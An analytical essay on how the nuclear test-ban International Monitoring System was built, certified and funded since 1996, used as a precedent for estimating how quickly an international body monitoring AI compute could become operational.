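# The build-out of the nuclear-test monitoring network as a guide to AI monitoring timelines

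## The nuclear-test monitoring network and the proposed AI counterpart

The International Monitoring System (IMS) is a worldwide network of stations and laboratories that detects nuclear explosions so that states can check compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. It will create a permanent organisation, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). An interim body in Vienna, the Preparatory Commission for the CTBTO ("the Commission"), has been building the network since 1997 and already publishes under the CTBTO name. By the end of 2025, the Commission had approved 307 of the 337 planned facilities, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

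Some researchers want similar oversight of artificial intelligence, through an international body that would check where large amounts of AI computing power are and how their owners use them. No such body exists, so estimates of how soon one could start work have to rely on precedents. The IMS is a natural one because the Commission built it across 89 countries, on a subject that governments guard closely, while several of the states that mattered most declined to ratify the treaty behind it.

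### What the treaty bans, and why it is not in force

Article I of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) forbids each party to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban covers every environment and has no lower size limit. A 1963 treaty had already prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground testing lawful. States carried out more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before 1996 and, according to CTBTO (2026), have tested on ten occasions since.

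The negotiators worked in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. They could not reach consensus, so the treaty text went to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states signed it on the first day.

States that sign a treaty must also ratify it through their own national procedures before it becomes binding. The CTBT has an unusually strict ratification rule, under which it enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that these states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and appeared on the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The list therefore includes nearly every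 country that had the technical base for a weapon, and any one of them can keep the treaty from entering into force, even if 35 of the 44 have ratified it.

By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified. The nine that still hold up the treaty are in different positions:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
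- Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted parity with the United States.

Russia's withdrawal changed its legal position, but the country still operates the 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna, according to Robert Floyd, head of the Commission's secretariat. He told this to the Kommersant correspondent Черненко in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*.

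Opposition to ratifying the test ban treaty still has consequences. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any return to testing could prompt other states to test in response.

### A commission to build the system first

The treaty requires a working verification system on the day it enters into force. Nobody can build a global sensor network in 180 days, so another organisation had to start the work before the permanent one legally existed. The signatories created the Commission for this purpose on 19 November 1996, and its secretariat started work in Vienna the following March.

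CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) required the Commission to run the monitoring network and its data centre "provisionally" while building them. It also required the Commission to take over, without a break in the work, a technical test that a group of scientific experts attached to the Geneva negotiations had already begun. Mayhew and Höfter, in *Navigating the CTBTO*, note that the Commission also absorbed some existing national stations, which made early operation easier. A timeline that begins in 1996 or 1997 therefore leaves out any earlier time spent on those stations and that test.

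States become members of the Commission by signing the treaty. The United States and China are members and host stations, although neither has ratified it. The Commission cannot yet carry out on-site inspections, the treaty's last resort, in which an international team goes to the place of a suspected test. States can request one only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, the Commission can only rehearse them, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in a field exercise in Namibia in 2026.

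Signatories also disagree about how fully to maintain the IMS while it is provisional. According to Mayhew and Höfter, some argue that until the treaty enters into force, the IMS exists only so that the Commission can qualify it for later use, and that full maintenance is premature. Others reply that neglecting the system now will lead to much higher costs later, and that it already provides valuable data.

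### How the network works

When complete, the IMS will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes four sensing methods:

| Method | What the stations pick up | Planned stations |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground, chiefly from underground tests | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 |
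| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for human hearing | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 80 |

The first three methods show that something released a burst of energy, and roughly where. They cannot always show that the source was nuclear, because the network also detects earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and chemical explosions such as the one that wrecked the port of Beirut in 2020. Radionuclide stations can supply the missing evidence, and the 16 laboratories help identify what they collect. The plan equips 40 of these stations to detect radioactive noble gases, which can escape from an underground explosion.

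The stations send their data over a closed communications network to the International Data Centre (IDC), the Commission's analysis centre in Vienna. The IDC passes the raw data and its own analysis to the states that have signed. Within hours of a suspected test, they receive an estimate of its place, time, depth and magnitude, and later any radionuclide findings. The IDC helps states verify compliance, but verification remains their responsibility. In 2025, about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states had access, while another 34 signatories did not yet have it.

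Each station goes through four steps. The first is a site survey. The 1996 treaty lists coordinates for every facility, but only a survey settles the exact location and technical design. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* records that the Commission has since approved changes to some of the original positions. The second step is installation, generally by a contractor that the Commission chooses through an international tender. Because states may one day use the data to accuse each other, each station digitally signs its data stream, and the equipment housings have devices that reveal tampering.

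The third step is certification, the Commission's formal finding that a station meets its technical specifications and delivers data to Vienna on time. The fourth is operation, normally by a local institution under contract to the Commission.

A station counts as installed once its equipment is in place and testing can begin. It can send data from then on, even before it is certified. At the end of 2025, eight stations were installed but not certified, so a count of certified stations slightly understates what the network can detect.

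### AI compute and a body to monitor it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of it. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts calculations and gives the size of a training run, the process in which a model learns from data. FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips can perform those calculations.

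The case for monitoring compute is that it is a physical input that can be counted. Training a frontier model takes very large amounts of it. The paper cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the compute used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. Compute also comes from specialised chips, which pass through a few narrow points between the factory and the user, where a regulator could count them. And the size of a training run is known before the finished model's abilities can be tested, and those tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

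The argument's weakness is that compute is only a proxy for ability. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given level of ability requires, so any fixed limit goes out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and propose that an expert panel revise the limits regularly, with ability tests as a guide. Whether that works depends on how quickly an international body can change its rules, and such bodies are generally seen as slow to do so.

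Proposals often mention thresholds of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster. A cluster at that speed would finish a run of that size in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters fall short of their rated speed, so the run would take longer, but probably still days. A cluster a hundred times slower would need nearly four months. An inspector who starts looking when a run begins on the faster cluster is likely to arrive after it ends, so the monitor has to know about the cluster in advance.

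An AI monitoring body would take declarations from governments and companies about their chips, data centres and largest training runs. It would check these by, for instance, consulting a registry that follows chips from factory to owner, auditing computing logs and inspecting sites. It would share its findings with member states. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe most of these checking tools, though their aim goes well beyond monitoring. One author belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and the paper sets out a "Compute Pause Button" that could block training runs above a threshold. They acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready and say they do not assume the political will exists. A body that only monitored and reported would depend less on unfinished hardware and need less political will.

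The comparison with the IMS is weakest on detection. North Korea has never signed the CTBT, but stations in other countries registered all six of its tests because shock waves cross borders. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so an AI monitoring body would depend much more on what the host state declares and whom it lets in, at least for the details of a run.

Protecting confidential information would also be harder for an AI monitoring body. The CTBT requires its future organisation to verify in the "least intrusive manner possible", and a seismic recording reveals little about the host country. Computing logs, however, could reveal a company's most valuable methods. The IDC can send its members raw data, but an AI body might have to send its members only conclusions and persuade them to trust its checks.

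### Three stages of being operational

How long the IMS took depends on the stage used as the endpoint, because a monitoring system becomes useful long before it is finished. The system reaches first useful data when it yields information that states can act on, however patchy. It reaches routine operation when it collects and shares data continuously under agreed procedures, and full coverage when every planned facility or site is monitored.

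When North Korea exploded its first nuclear device in October 2006, 22 stations of the International Monitoring System registered the event, and the International Data Centre placed it within an area of 880 square kilometres, equal to a circle about 33 kilometres across. The test came ten years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, so the network took at most ten years to produce useful data. It probably took much less time, because the national stations it inherited gave it some working capacity from its early years.

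Routine operation is harder to date because it depends on how "agreed" is read. CTBTO reports that states received the data in near real time, and the reviewed analysis within the set deadlines, for all six announced tests. By that standard the service was routine by 2006. But the IDC still runs in what CTBTO calls its "provisional mode of operation", and its operations manual remains a draft. If "agreed" means formally adopted, the IMS has not reached this stage after thirty years. The practical reading is the better guide for a forecast because governments condemned the tests without waiting for the manual.

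Full coverage has not arrived on any reading. Thirty facilities still lacked certification at the end of 2025.

In September 2017, 189 stations registered the sixth test, and the area of uncertainty shrank to 109 square kilometres, about an eighth of the earlier figure. The extra stations explain only part of this improvement, because the explosion was also much larger. Its magnitude was 6.07, against 4.08 in 2006, so its ground waves were roughly a hundred times stronger. CTBTO credits both causes but does not say how much each contributed.

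For an AI monitoring body, the first useful data might be a partial register of the largest data centres in a handful of countries. Routine operation would mean that declarations arrive on schedule, checks follow a common method and findings go to all members. Full coverage would mean monitoring every site above the threshold in every country that has one. The IMS has had a fixed list of facilities since 1996, but the list of AI sites would grow as companies build more data centres, and smaller sites would be added if better algorithms force the threshold down. An AI body could therefore reach full coverage one year and lose it the next.

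## How long the network took, stage by stage

How long the network took depends on where the count starts and ends. It took fourteen months from March 1997, when the Commission's secretariat started work, to May 1998, when the monitoring stations recorded nuclear tests in India and Pakistan. It has taken 49 years so far if the count starts in 1976, when scientists began to design the network, and ends when the Commission certifies the last facility. A timeline estimate for an AI monitoring body depends heavily on which of these periods it is based on.

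### Twenty years of preparation

The idea of a global listening network is almost forty years older than the treaty. In July 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and discussed a network of about 170 "control posts" on land, which nobody built. The United States then began a large seismic research programme, which had cost about $450 million by 1970 and set up 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismological institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked there.

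The design of the present system goes back to the Group of Scientific Experts, which the forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament created in Geneva on 22 July 1976. Console, an Italian member of the Group, recounts in *The GSE Story* (2025) that two Swedish researchers had pushed for it because they thought occasional expert meetings would never produce anything concrete. The Group's task was to specify a global network of existing and planned seismic stations, the links to carry their data, and centres to analyse it. Soviet and American scientists both took part, and every report, procedure and data format needed unanimous agreement.

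The Group existed for twenty years but worked only part-time, meeting in Geneva once or twice a year. Its first five sessions, which ended with its first full report in March 1978, took fewer than forty days, although members also did research at home. Politics also slowed the work. States began to negotiate the treaty only in 1994, and some had long objected to sharing continuous recordings from their stations. The end of the Cold War removed those objections, according to North and Stead in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*. Technology was a further limit, because in the 1970s the Group planned to send data by telex at 80 bits per second.

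Between 1984 and 2000 the Group tested its methods in three international trials, known as the Group of Scientific Experts Technical Tests (GSETT). In the first, GSETT-1 in 1984, countries simply exchanged readings. Analysts measured when seismic waves arrived and how strong they were, and sent the figures over the World Meteorological Organization's telex network.

GSETT-2 was much more ambitious. The Group agreed on it in 1987 and ran the main phase from 22 April to 9 June 1991. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days in a row, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed it. The communications links worked very well, but the analysis had problems:

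- About a fifth of the 65,000 wave arrivals that countries reported reached the centres after the deadline.
- The centres could not match more than half of the arrivals to any event.
- Final bulletins generally came out a day or two behind a seven-day schedule, and a few were more than two weeks late.
- All four centres reported only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins.

About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many small quarry blasts there but covered Africa and South America thinly. The experts also found it very hard to reconcile the results of four centres and concluded that a single centre would be better.

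They applied this lesson in GSETT-3. A single prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, funded by the US government, began receiving data from northern Europe in 1993. It started full operation on 1 January 1995, three and a half years after GSETT-2 ended. Nine to twelve analysts worked seven days a week and published a bulletin of the world's seismic events within 48 hours of the end of each day. From June 1996 they worked a five-day week, and a bulletin could take up to five days. The centre covered every day until February 2000 except for one week in May 1995, after a database failure, and its bulletins listed 99,212 events.

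GSETT-3 fell short of its planned size. In August 1994 the Group expected 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, but by September 1996 the trial had 43 and 90. Even so, it gave the Commission a large head start. In August 1996, a month before the treaty opened for signature and before the Commission existed, the trial already included 32 of the 50 primary seismic stations planned for the IMS and 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). These 70 stations were 41% of the planned seismic network and 21% of all 337 planned facilities.

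This inheritance had gaps. Some of the stations did not meet the Group's technical specifications, though they contributed a good deal. Detection was much better in some regions than in others. The trial was also almost entirely seismic at first. The Arlington centre received its first radionuclide data in 1996 and could not process infrasound data until 1998. In 2000, only two of the planned underwater microphone stations were operating.

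The negotiators chose monitoring technologies partly because they were already mature, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's 1998 brochure *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Research and Development Plans and Accomplishments*. Some of the tools proposed for AI monitoring are much less mature.

### Certified facilities, year by year

The Commission began work on the stations in the second half of 1997. By mid-2001 it had surveyed 258 sites, about 80% of the stations, CTBTO reported at the time. The first certification, in 2000, went to a large group of linked seismic sensors in south-eastern Norway. It was built between 1968 and 1970 and later refurbished, so it was already about thirty years old when it was certified.

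| Date | Certified facilities | Share of 337 | Added since the previous row | Years since signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 12 | 4% | 12 | 4 |
| End of 2001 | 24 | 7% | 12 | 5 |
| End of 2002 | 47 | 14% | 23 | 6 |
| End of 2003 | 83 | 25% | 36 | 7 |
| End of 2004 | 124 | 37% | 41 | 8 |
| End of 2005 | 162 | 48% | 38 | 9 |
| End of 2008 | 245 | 73% | 83 | 12 |
| 2019 | 300 | 89% | 55 | 23 |
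| November 2021 | 303 | 90% | 3 | 25 |
| End of 2025 | 307 | 91% | 4 | 29 |

The totals for 2000 to 2002 are partly calculated from other figures. CTBTO's *Background note* from early 2002 counts 24 certified facilities, 12 of them certified the previous year, and CTBTO's annual report for 2002 adds 23. The sum, 47, matches CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003* (2008), which gives 36 new certifications and a total of 83. The next two rows add up the stations and laboratories in CTBTO's annual report for 2004 and its report for 2005. The 2008 total comes from CTBTO's *2008 in retrospect*, and a conference abstract, *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, reports the 300th certification. The 2021 figure comes from Ringdal and colleagues.

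The Commission certified 162 facilities from 2004 through 2008, or about 32 a year. It certified another 55 from 2009 through 2019, or 5 a year, and 7 more from 2020 through 2025, or about 1 a year.

The five-year average does not show an earlier slowdown. Certifications peaked at 41 in 2004 and averaged about 28 a year from 2006 to 2008, a drop of about a third before the network was three-quarters complete. The start was also slow, with only 24 certifications in the first two years. The Commission certified roughly 30 or more facilities a year for only about six years, from 2003 to 2008.

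While the Commission was building fastest, the number of certified stations ran two to three years behind the number installed. According to CTBTO's annual report for 2000, about 31% of the stations were installed or close to meeting the specifications at the end of that year, up from 16% a year earlier. Only 12 facilities were certified by then. The Commission had finished installing 122 stations by the end of February 2002, but it did not have a similar number certified (119) until the end of 2004. It had 244 stations in place by the end of 2006, according to that year's annual report, and reached 245 certified facilities, including laboratories, two years later. The installed figures for the early years include older national stations that still needed upgrades.

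At the end of 2025 the gap had almost closed, with 301 stations installed and 293 certified. Of the 28 uncertified stations, eight were installed but awaiting certification, two were under construction, and five were in contract negotiations. Work had not started on the other 13. Two of the 16 laboratories also lacked certification. Of the four sensing methods, only the hydroacoustic one, with 11 stations, was complete.

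The 91% figure also overstates the network's ability to detect noble gases. By the end of 2025, the Commission had installed 32 of the 40 planned noble gas systems and certified 26, or 65% of the planned total. The Commission can certify a station's particle equipment long before its noble gas equipment. At Longyearbyen, on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, it certified the particle equipment in 2003 and the noble gas equipment in 2012.

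### What the unfinished network detected

The system was useful before the Commission had certified anything. The US Geological Survey's earthquake centre began using readings from Arlington in 1995, and the number of events for which it could give a magnitude rose sharply that year. The International Seismological Centre, which compiles a global earthquake catalogue, discovered fewer new events of its own, mainly because Arlington had already found those in the southern oceans.

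The network's first real test came in May 1998, when India and Pakistan set off nuclear explosions. Ringdal and colleagues report that the IMS detected these and that the signatory states received the results quickly, in special sessions of the Commission. They credit the International Data Centre with the analysis, but the centre in Vienna took over from the prototype in Arlington only on 20 February 2000, so the work in 1998 must have relied heavily on the prototype. Neither country had kept its tests secret, so the network mainly gave governments independent confirmation. That still counts as first useful data, and it came 20 months after the treaty opened for signature and two years before the first certification.

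The seismic stations that matter most for detecting underground tests were ready early. NORSAR's *Estimating global and regional IMS detection capability* (2002) found that 35 of the 49 primary stations in its study were operating in July 2001, when the Commission had certified no more than 24 facilities of any kind.

About half of the network was certified when North Korea carried out its first test in October 2006, and roughly three-quarters of its stations were in place. Scoop's *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban* describes the system as only partly complete and still in test mode. The 22 stations that registered the explosion were a small part of the network, as one would expect, because almost half of the planned stations do not measure ground waves and the signal from a small explosion is lost in background noise at many of the others.

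North Korea tested again in 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The network detected all five explosions. Over these years the certified share of the network rose from about 73% to just under 89%. The extra stations improved the location estimates but weren't needed for detection, because a half-certified network had already detected the smallest of North Korea's six tests.

This is good evidence that a partial network can be valuable, but all six explosions took place in one country, which announced them. They provide little evidence of how the network would have performed against a state that tried to hide a very small test. The Department of Energy's brochure describes very small and deliberately masked explosions as the main challenge in monitoring the treaty, and the missing stations are most likely to matter in these cases.

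States used the data while the network was still being built. By the end of 2004, when the Commission had certified 37% of the facilities, states had set up about 85 national centres to receive data from Vienna, and by 2008 more than 100. EARTH's *Beyond the bomb* reports that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the Commission's secretariat, later said it was operating the network "as if we were into force". About 20 of the 170 seismic stations were still missing at the time.

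### Choosing the dates, and the errors to avoid

The table below shows the number of years from four possible starting points to four possible endpoints. May 1998 stands for first useful data. February 2000 stands for routine operation in the practical sense, since Vienna took over the daily service then. Judging by the pace of certification at the time, half of the facilities were certified by early 2006.

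| Starting point | First useful data (May 1998) | Routine operation (February 2000) | Half certified (early 2006) | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts created, July 1976 | 22 | 24 | 30 | more than 49 |
| GSETT-2 ends, June 1991 | 7 | 9 | 15 | more than 34 |
| Treaty opens for signature, September 1996 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 9.5 | more than 29 |
| Secretariat starts work, March 1997 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 9 | more than 28 |

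Counting from signature alone makes the early stages look much faster than they were. The network produced useful data within two years of signature because the signatories inherited 70 seismic stations, a working data centre and about 1,000 pages of documentation from GSETT-3. An AI monitoring body that began without anything similar would need extra time to prepare.

How much time to add is a matter of judgement. Twenty years is too long, because the Group met for only a few weeks a year and had no treaty to prepare for until the 1990s. The shortest period the record supports is the three and a half years between the end of GSETT-2 and the start of full operation in Arlington. Even that may be too short for AI, because the experts already had national stations and fifteen years of joint work behind them.

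The head start also helped the permanent organisation less than one might expect. The Vienna data centre needed almost three years from the start of the secretariat to take over a service already running in Arlington, and software was still being transferred until early 2002.

**Counting to the last station.** An estimate based on when the last station is finished would put an AI monitoring body at least 29 years away, although the IMS was doing much of its job long before that point. The final stations have also come more slowly than the rest, so the pace of one period is a poor guide to the next. At the end of 2008, 92 facilities were missing. At 32 a year, the Commission would have finished before the end of 2011, but 30 were still missing fourteen years after that.

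Projecting the recent pace forward is no more reliable. At 7 certifications in six years, the last 30 would take about 26 years, until the early 2050s. But certifications don't come at a steady rate, because many of the missing stations depend on decisions by particular governments. A political change could allow several at once or none at all.

The last certification would not end the work either, because equipment wears out. When the Commission makes a major change to a station, it has to revalidate the station's certification. In 2025 it certified one new station and revalidated ten existing ones, along with one noble gas system. Over 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support that year. An AI monitoring body would face the same demand on its staff, and its inspection methods could go out of date faster than a seismometer does.

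The network produced useful data before its stations were certified. The first certificate came in 2000, two years after the Indian and Pakistani tests and five years after Arlington began its daily bulletins. In 2001, at most 7% of the network was certified, but 71% of the primary seismic stations in NORSAR's study were operating. For the years of fastest building, the installed total is a better measure of what the network could detect, and the certified total shows roughly where the network stood two or three years earlier.

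Certification matters when states need to rely on the data in a dispute. In 1996 the Group of Scientific Experts listed data authentication procedures among the things the permanent system still had to test and adopt. Until it did, a government accused of breaking the treaty could more easily have questioned the recordings. An AI monitoring body would probably face this problem sooner, because it would depend on declarations and computing logs from the organisations it was checking. It could publish a useful register of data centres within a few years but still need much longer to produce findings that could support an accusation.

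## What the network cost and how it was paid for

The Commission's budgets from 1997 through 2025 total about $3.15 billion, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025). About 80% of that paid for verification, including $557.57 million for installing and upgrading stations. These figures help estimate the cost of an AI monitoring body, but a timeline estimate also depends on whether a shortage of money delayed the network. For most of the network's history, a lack of money probably caused only a small part of the delay. The recent evidence is more worrying, because in 2026 several verification bodies ran short of cash when their largest members paid late or only in part.

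### Where the money went

The Commission sets its budget partly in dollars and partly in euros to limit its losses when exchange rates move. The 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. The headline figure of $139.3 million counts a euro as one dollar, but at the rate CTBTO used for the 29-year total, the budget was worth about $149 million.

The $557.57 million for stations averages about $1.9 million for each of the 301 stations installed by the end of 2025. This is only a rough guide, because the sum includes later upgrades as well as first construction, and an underwater station off a remote island costs far more than new equipment for an existing seismic station.

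Other verification work, including operating the stations, analysing their data and preparing for on-site inspections, cost nearly $2 billion, about three and a half times as much as the stations themselves. At the end of 2025, 103 of the secretariat's 325 fixed-term staff worked in the data centre's division and 78 in the division responsible for the stations. An AI monitoring body would have few sensors to build, so it would probably spend an even larger share of its budget on staff.

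The $3.15 billion understates the full cost because states paid for much outside the budget, including the Arlington data centre and the seismic stations that the Commission inherited. Host states still pay to operate and maintain the auxiliary seismic stations, while the Commission pays only to authenticate their data and send it to Vienna. The United States has also donated analysis software. The European Union has given more than €36 million since 2006, or less than €2 million a year on average.

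Early cost estimates were much too low. *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* (Giovannini 2021) cites CTBTO sources who put the cost of building and running the network at nearly $1 billion, against an initial estimate of roughly $80 million. The higher figure includes decades of operation, which the initial estimate may not, but installing and upgrading stations alone cost seven times the initial estimate. Anyone estimating the cost of an AI monitoring body today has even less experience to draw on than the treaty's negotiators had, so early estimates for one could also be much too low.

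### Whether money set the pace

If funding had set the pace of the build-out, certifications should have risen and fallen with the budget. The annual budget was about $100 million in 2007, according to The Washington Times (2007). US consumer prices have risen by about 55% since then, so the two budgets had similar purchasing power.

| | 2007 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget at the time | about $100 million | $139.3 million |
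| Budget in 2025 prices | about $155 million | $139.3 million |
| New certifications a year | about 28 (average for 2006–2008) | 1 |

Even at the less favourable exchange rate, the Commission had only about 10% less to spend in 2025 than in 2007, but it certified one facility, down from about 28.

Two years make for a weak test, but the Commission's capital spending supports the same conclusion. CTBTO reports that the Commission spent $23.5 million from its Capital Investment Fund in 2025, compared with an average of about $19 million a year since 1997. Inflation probably cancels out that increase, but it can't explain such a large fall in certifications. Most of the money now has to go to renewing existing stations.

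The Commission also ended the 2022–2023 budget period with a surplus of $26.1 million. Member states gave up their claim to only $12.4 million of it, though they could have left the rest with the Commission if a lack of money had been delaying new stations.

The missing stations would also cost little by comparison. At the end of 2025, 20 stations still needed a contract, construction or both. At the average of $1.9 million each, they would cost about $37 million. The remaining sites are probably more difficult than average, but even at three times that price they would cost less than one year's budget. The main obstacles are therefore likely to be political, and more money would not remove them.

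Money may have mattered more in the early years. Giovannini writes that member states funded the network generously to sustain momentum for ratification. She says the build-up then slowed after the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, the US Senate's vote against ratification in 1999 and the falling-out between Russia and the United States over Kosovo. The certification record doesn't show this slowdown. Allowing for the lag between installation and certification, a slowdown in 1999 should have been visible by about 2002, but certifications kept rising until 2004. The Commission may still have built more slowly than it had hoped.

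American arrears are more likely to have slowed construction. By May 2007 the United States owed $38 million, accumulated since 2002, and officials in Vienna warned that they could not complete the network without it. At the average cost per station, $38 million would have paid for about 20 stations, or about eight months of work at the pace of 2004–2008. That is an upper estimate, because not all of the money would have gone to construction. The arrears might explain part of the drop in certifications after 2004, but they can't explain why the network is still incomplete nearly two decades later.

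A budget of the Commission's size should therefore be enough for an AI monitoring body to make steady progress, if the money arrives early. Nothing in this record supports a forecast that doubling the budget would halve the schedule.

### Dues, arrears and stations built in place of payment

The Commission gets most of its money from assessed contributions, the yearly dues of its member states. The treaty bases each state's share on the United Nations budget scale, adjusted for differences in membership. That scale depends largely on national income, so a few rich countries pay most of the total. In 2007 the United States owed nearly a quarter.

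Article IV of the treaty also lets a state build or upgrade stations at its own expense and deduct the cost from its dues, an arrangement called reduced assessment. The deduction can't exceed half of a state's dues in any year, but the state can spread it over several years. For example, a state that owes $2 million a year and builds a $3 million station could deduct $1 million a year for three years. The Commission receives less cash but avoids the cost of building the station. The state can use its own contractors and spend the money at home, and that spending is easier to defend in a national budget.

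Reduced assessment only works for states with large dues. The lowest rate on the UN scale is 0.001%, or about $1,400 a year on the Commission's 2025 budget. A state paying that rate could deduct no more than half of that, $700 a year, so it would never recover the cost of a station.

This limitation would matter less for AI, because much of the world's AI compute is in countries that would owe large dues. The United States could, for instance, build a chip registry or secure rooms for auditing computing logs, and deduct the cost from its dues. But the state under inspection would then be building the equipment used to inspect it, so an AI body would need its own version of the Commission's certification and tamper checks before other states could trust that equipment.

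Collecting the dues has become harder. By the end of 2025, states had paid 84.3% of the dollar portion of that year's dues, down from 95.4% a year earlier, and 83.5% of the euro portion, down from 93.4%. The unpaid dues totaled about $24 million, roughly what the Commission spent from its capital fund that year.

CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) shows that by 31 December, 104 states had paid the year's dues in full, 20 had paid in part and the other 63 signatories had paid nothing. China, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Russia had paid in full, but the United States had paid only part. The list gives no amounts, but no other contributor of comparable size was behind, so the United States probably owed most of the unpaid total.

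China was also late in 2026. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that 91 states had paid the year's dues in full by 21 June. The United States was not among them, and China had paid only part. China was still not on CTBTO's list of full payers for 23 August. This may mean little, since China had paid in full by the end of 2025. But staff and station operators need paying every month, and a body with small reserves can run out of cash while it waits for late payments.

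The Commission has few ways to make a large state pay. The United States lost its voting rights in May 2007, a light penalty in a body that tries to settle its budget by consensus. Officials in Vienna worried more that other countries would withhold their dues too.

The United States left part of its CTBTO dues unpaid in 2025, but CTBTO lists it among the states that voluntarily gave money, equipment or services that year. Voluntary support lets a government choose what it pays for, so it is much less useful for funding the rest of an organisation's work. For an AI monitoring body, that would include less popular tasks such as inspecting its own largest funders.

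### The cost of keeping the network running

CTBTO says it has so far put off replacing the stations' major equipment by extending its life, but that running equipment beyond its useful life is not viable. Putting off replacement keeps yearly budgets down but leads to larger bills later.

The secretariat has pressed member states to deal with this since 2023, under the name "IMS sustainment". It proposed two stages, the first covering 2024–2025. It estimated future costs from the age and expected lifespan of each station's equipment, tested how far those estimates could vary, and published its methods and results in seven papers. It intends to update the strategy every six years. In 2025 it presented costed options for the second stage, which member states are still debating.

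Part of the debate concerns the auxiliary seismic stations. Host states pay for their upkeep, and the secretariat has estimated the cost of sustaining them. In 2024 the certified auxiliary stations delivered 84.1% of the data they should have, compared with 87.8% for the primary seismic stations, which the Commission supports. The gap is small, and the underwater stations, which the Commission also supports, delivered 84.5%. These figures don't show that leaving the bills with host states has badly damaged the network, although equipment that is close to failing can still deliver data.

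Member states gave up $12.4 million from the 2022–2023 surplus as one-off funding, and $9.9 million of it went to sustainment. But in late 2025 they adopted a budget with "zero nominal growth" for 2026–2027, which keeps the number of dollars and euros the same whatever happens to prices. At 3% inflation, such a budget buys about 6% less after two years.

The EU (2025) agreed with the head of the secretariat that the freeze would have consequences for sustaining the network. In May 2026 the EU (2026) spoke of risks to the network's performance and rising "technical debt", the backlog of postponed upgrades and replacements. Member states were still discussing an update to the 2027 budget that summer, and the EU supported a version the secretariat had presented in July.

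Giovannini attributes the trouble to politics. New stations attracted enthusiasm, visibility and media attention that repairs do not, and it is hard to persuade taxpayers to keep funding a treaty that has no realistic prospect of entering into force soon. She adds that the Commission cannot change the network's design until the treaty enters into force, even to adopt cheaper technology such as commercial satellites. It can still modernise equipment within the existing design, and in 2025 it installed five next-generation noble gas systems.

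An AI monitoring body would face these costs sooner, because companies replace AI chips every few years. A founding budget that covered only construction would start to fall short within a few years. A body that had to wait for a treaty before changing its methods would be even worse off.

### The payment crises of 2026

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites in some 180 countries, had more urgent funding problems in 2026. It warned its board in June that it could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45% of the agency's dues, and both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The agency was still in financial crisis when its members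 met in September.

The article traces part of the problem to the Geneva Group, in which the main Western contributors consult on holding down the cost of international organisations. In the 1980s the group began to press for budgets that rose no faster than inflation, and later for budgets frozen in cash terms. Decades of restraint left these organisations with less room to absorb a late payment. The Commission's frozen budget follows the same policy.

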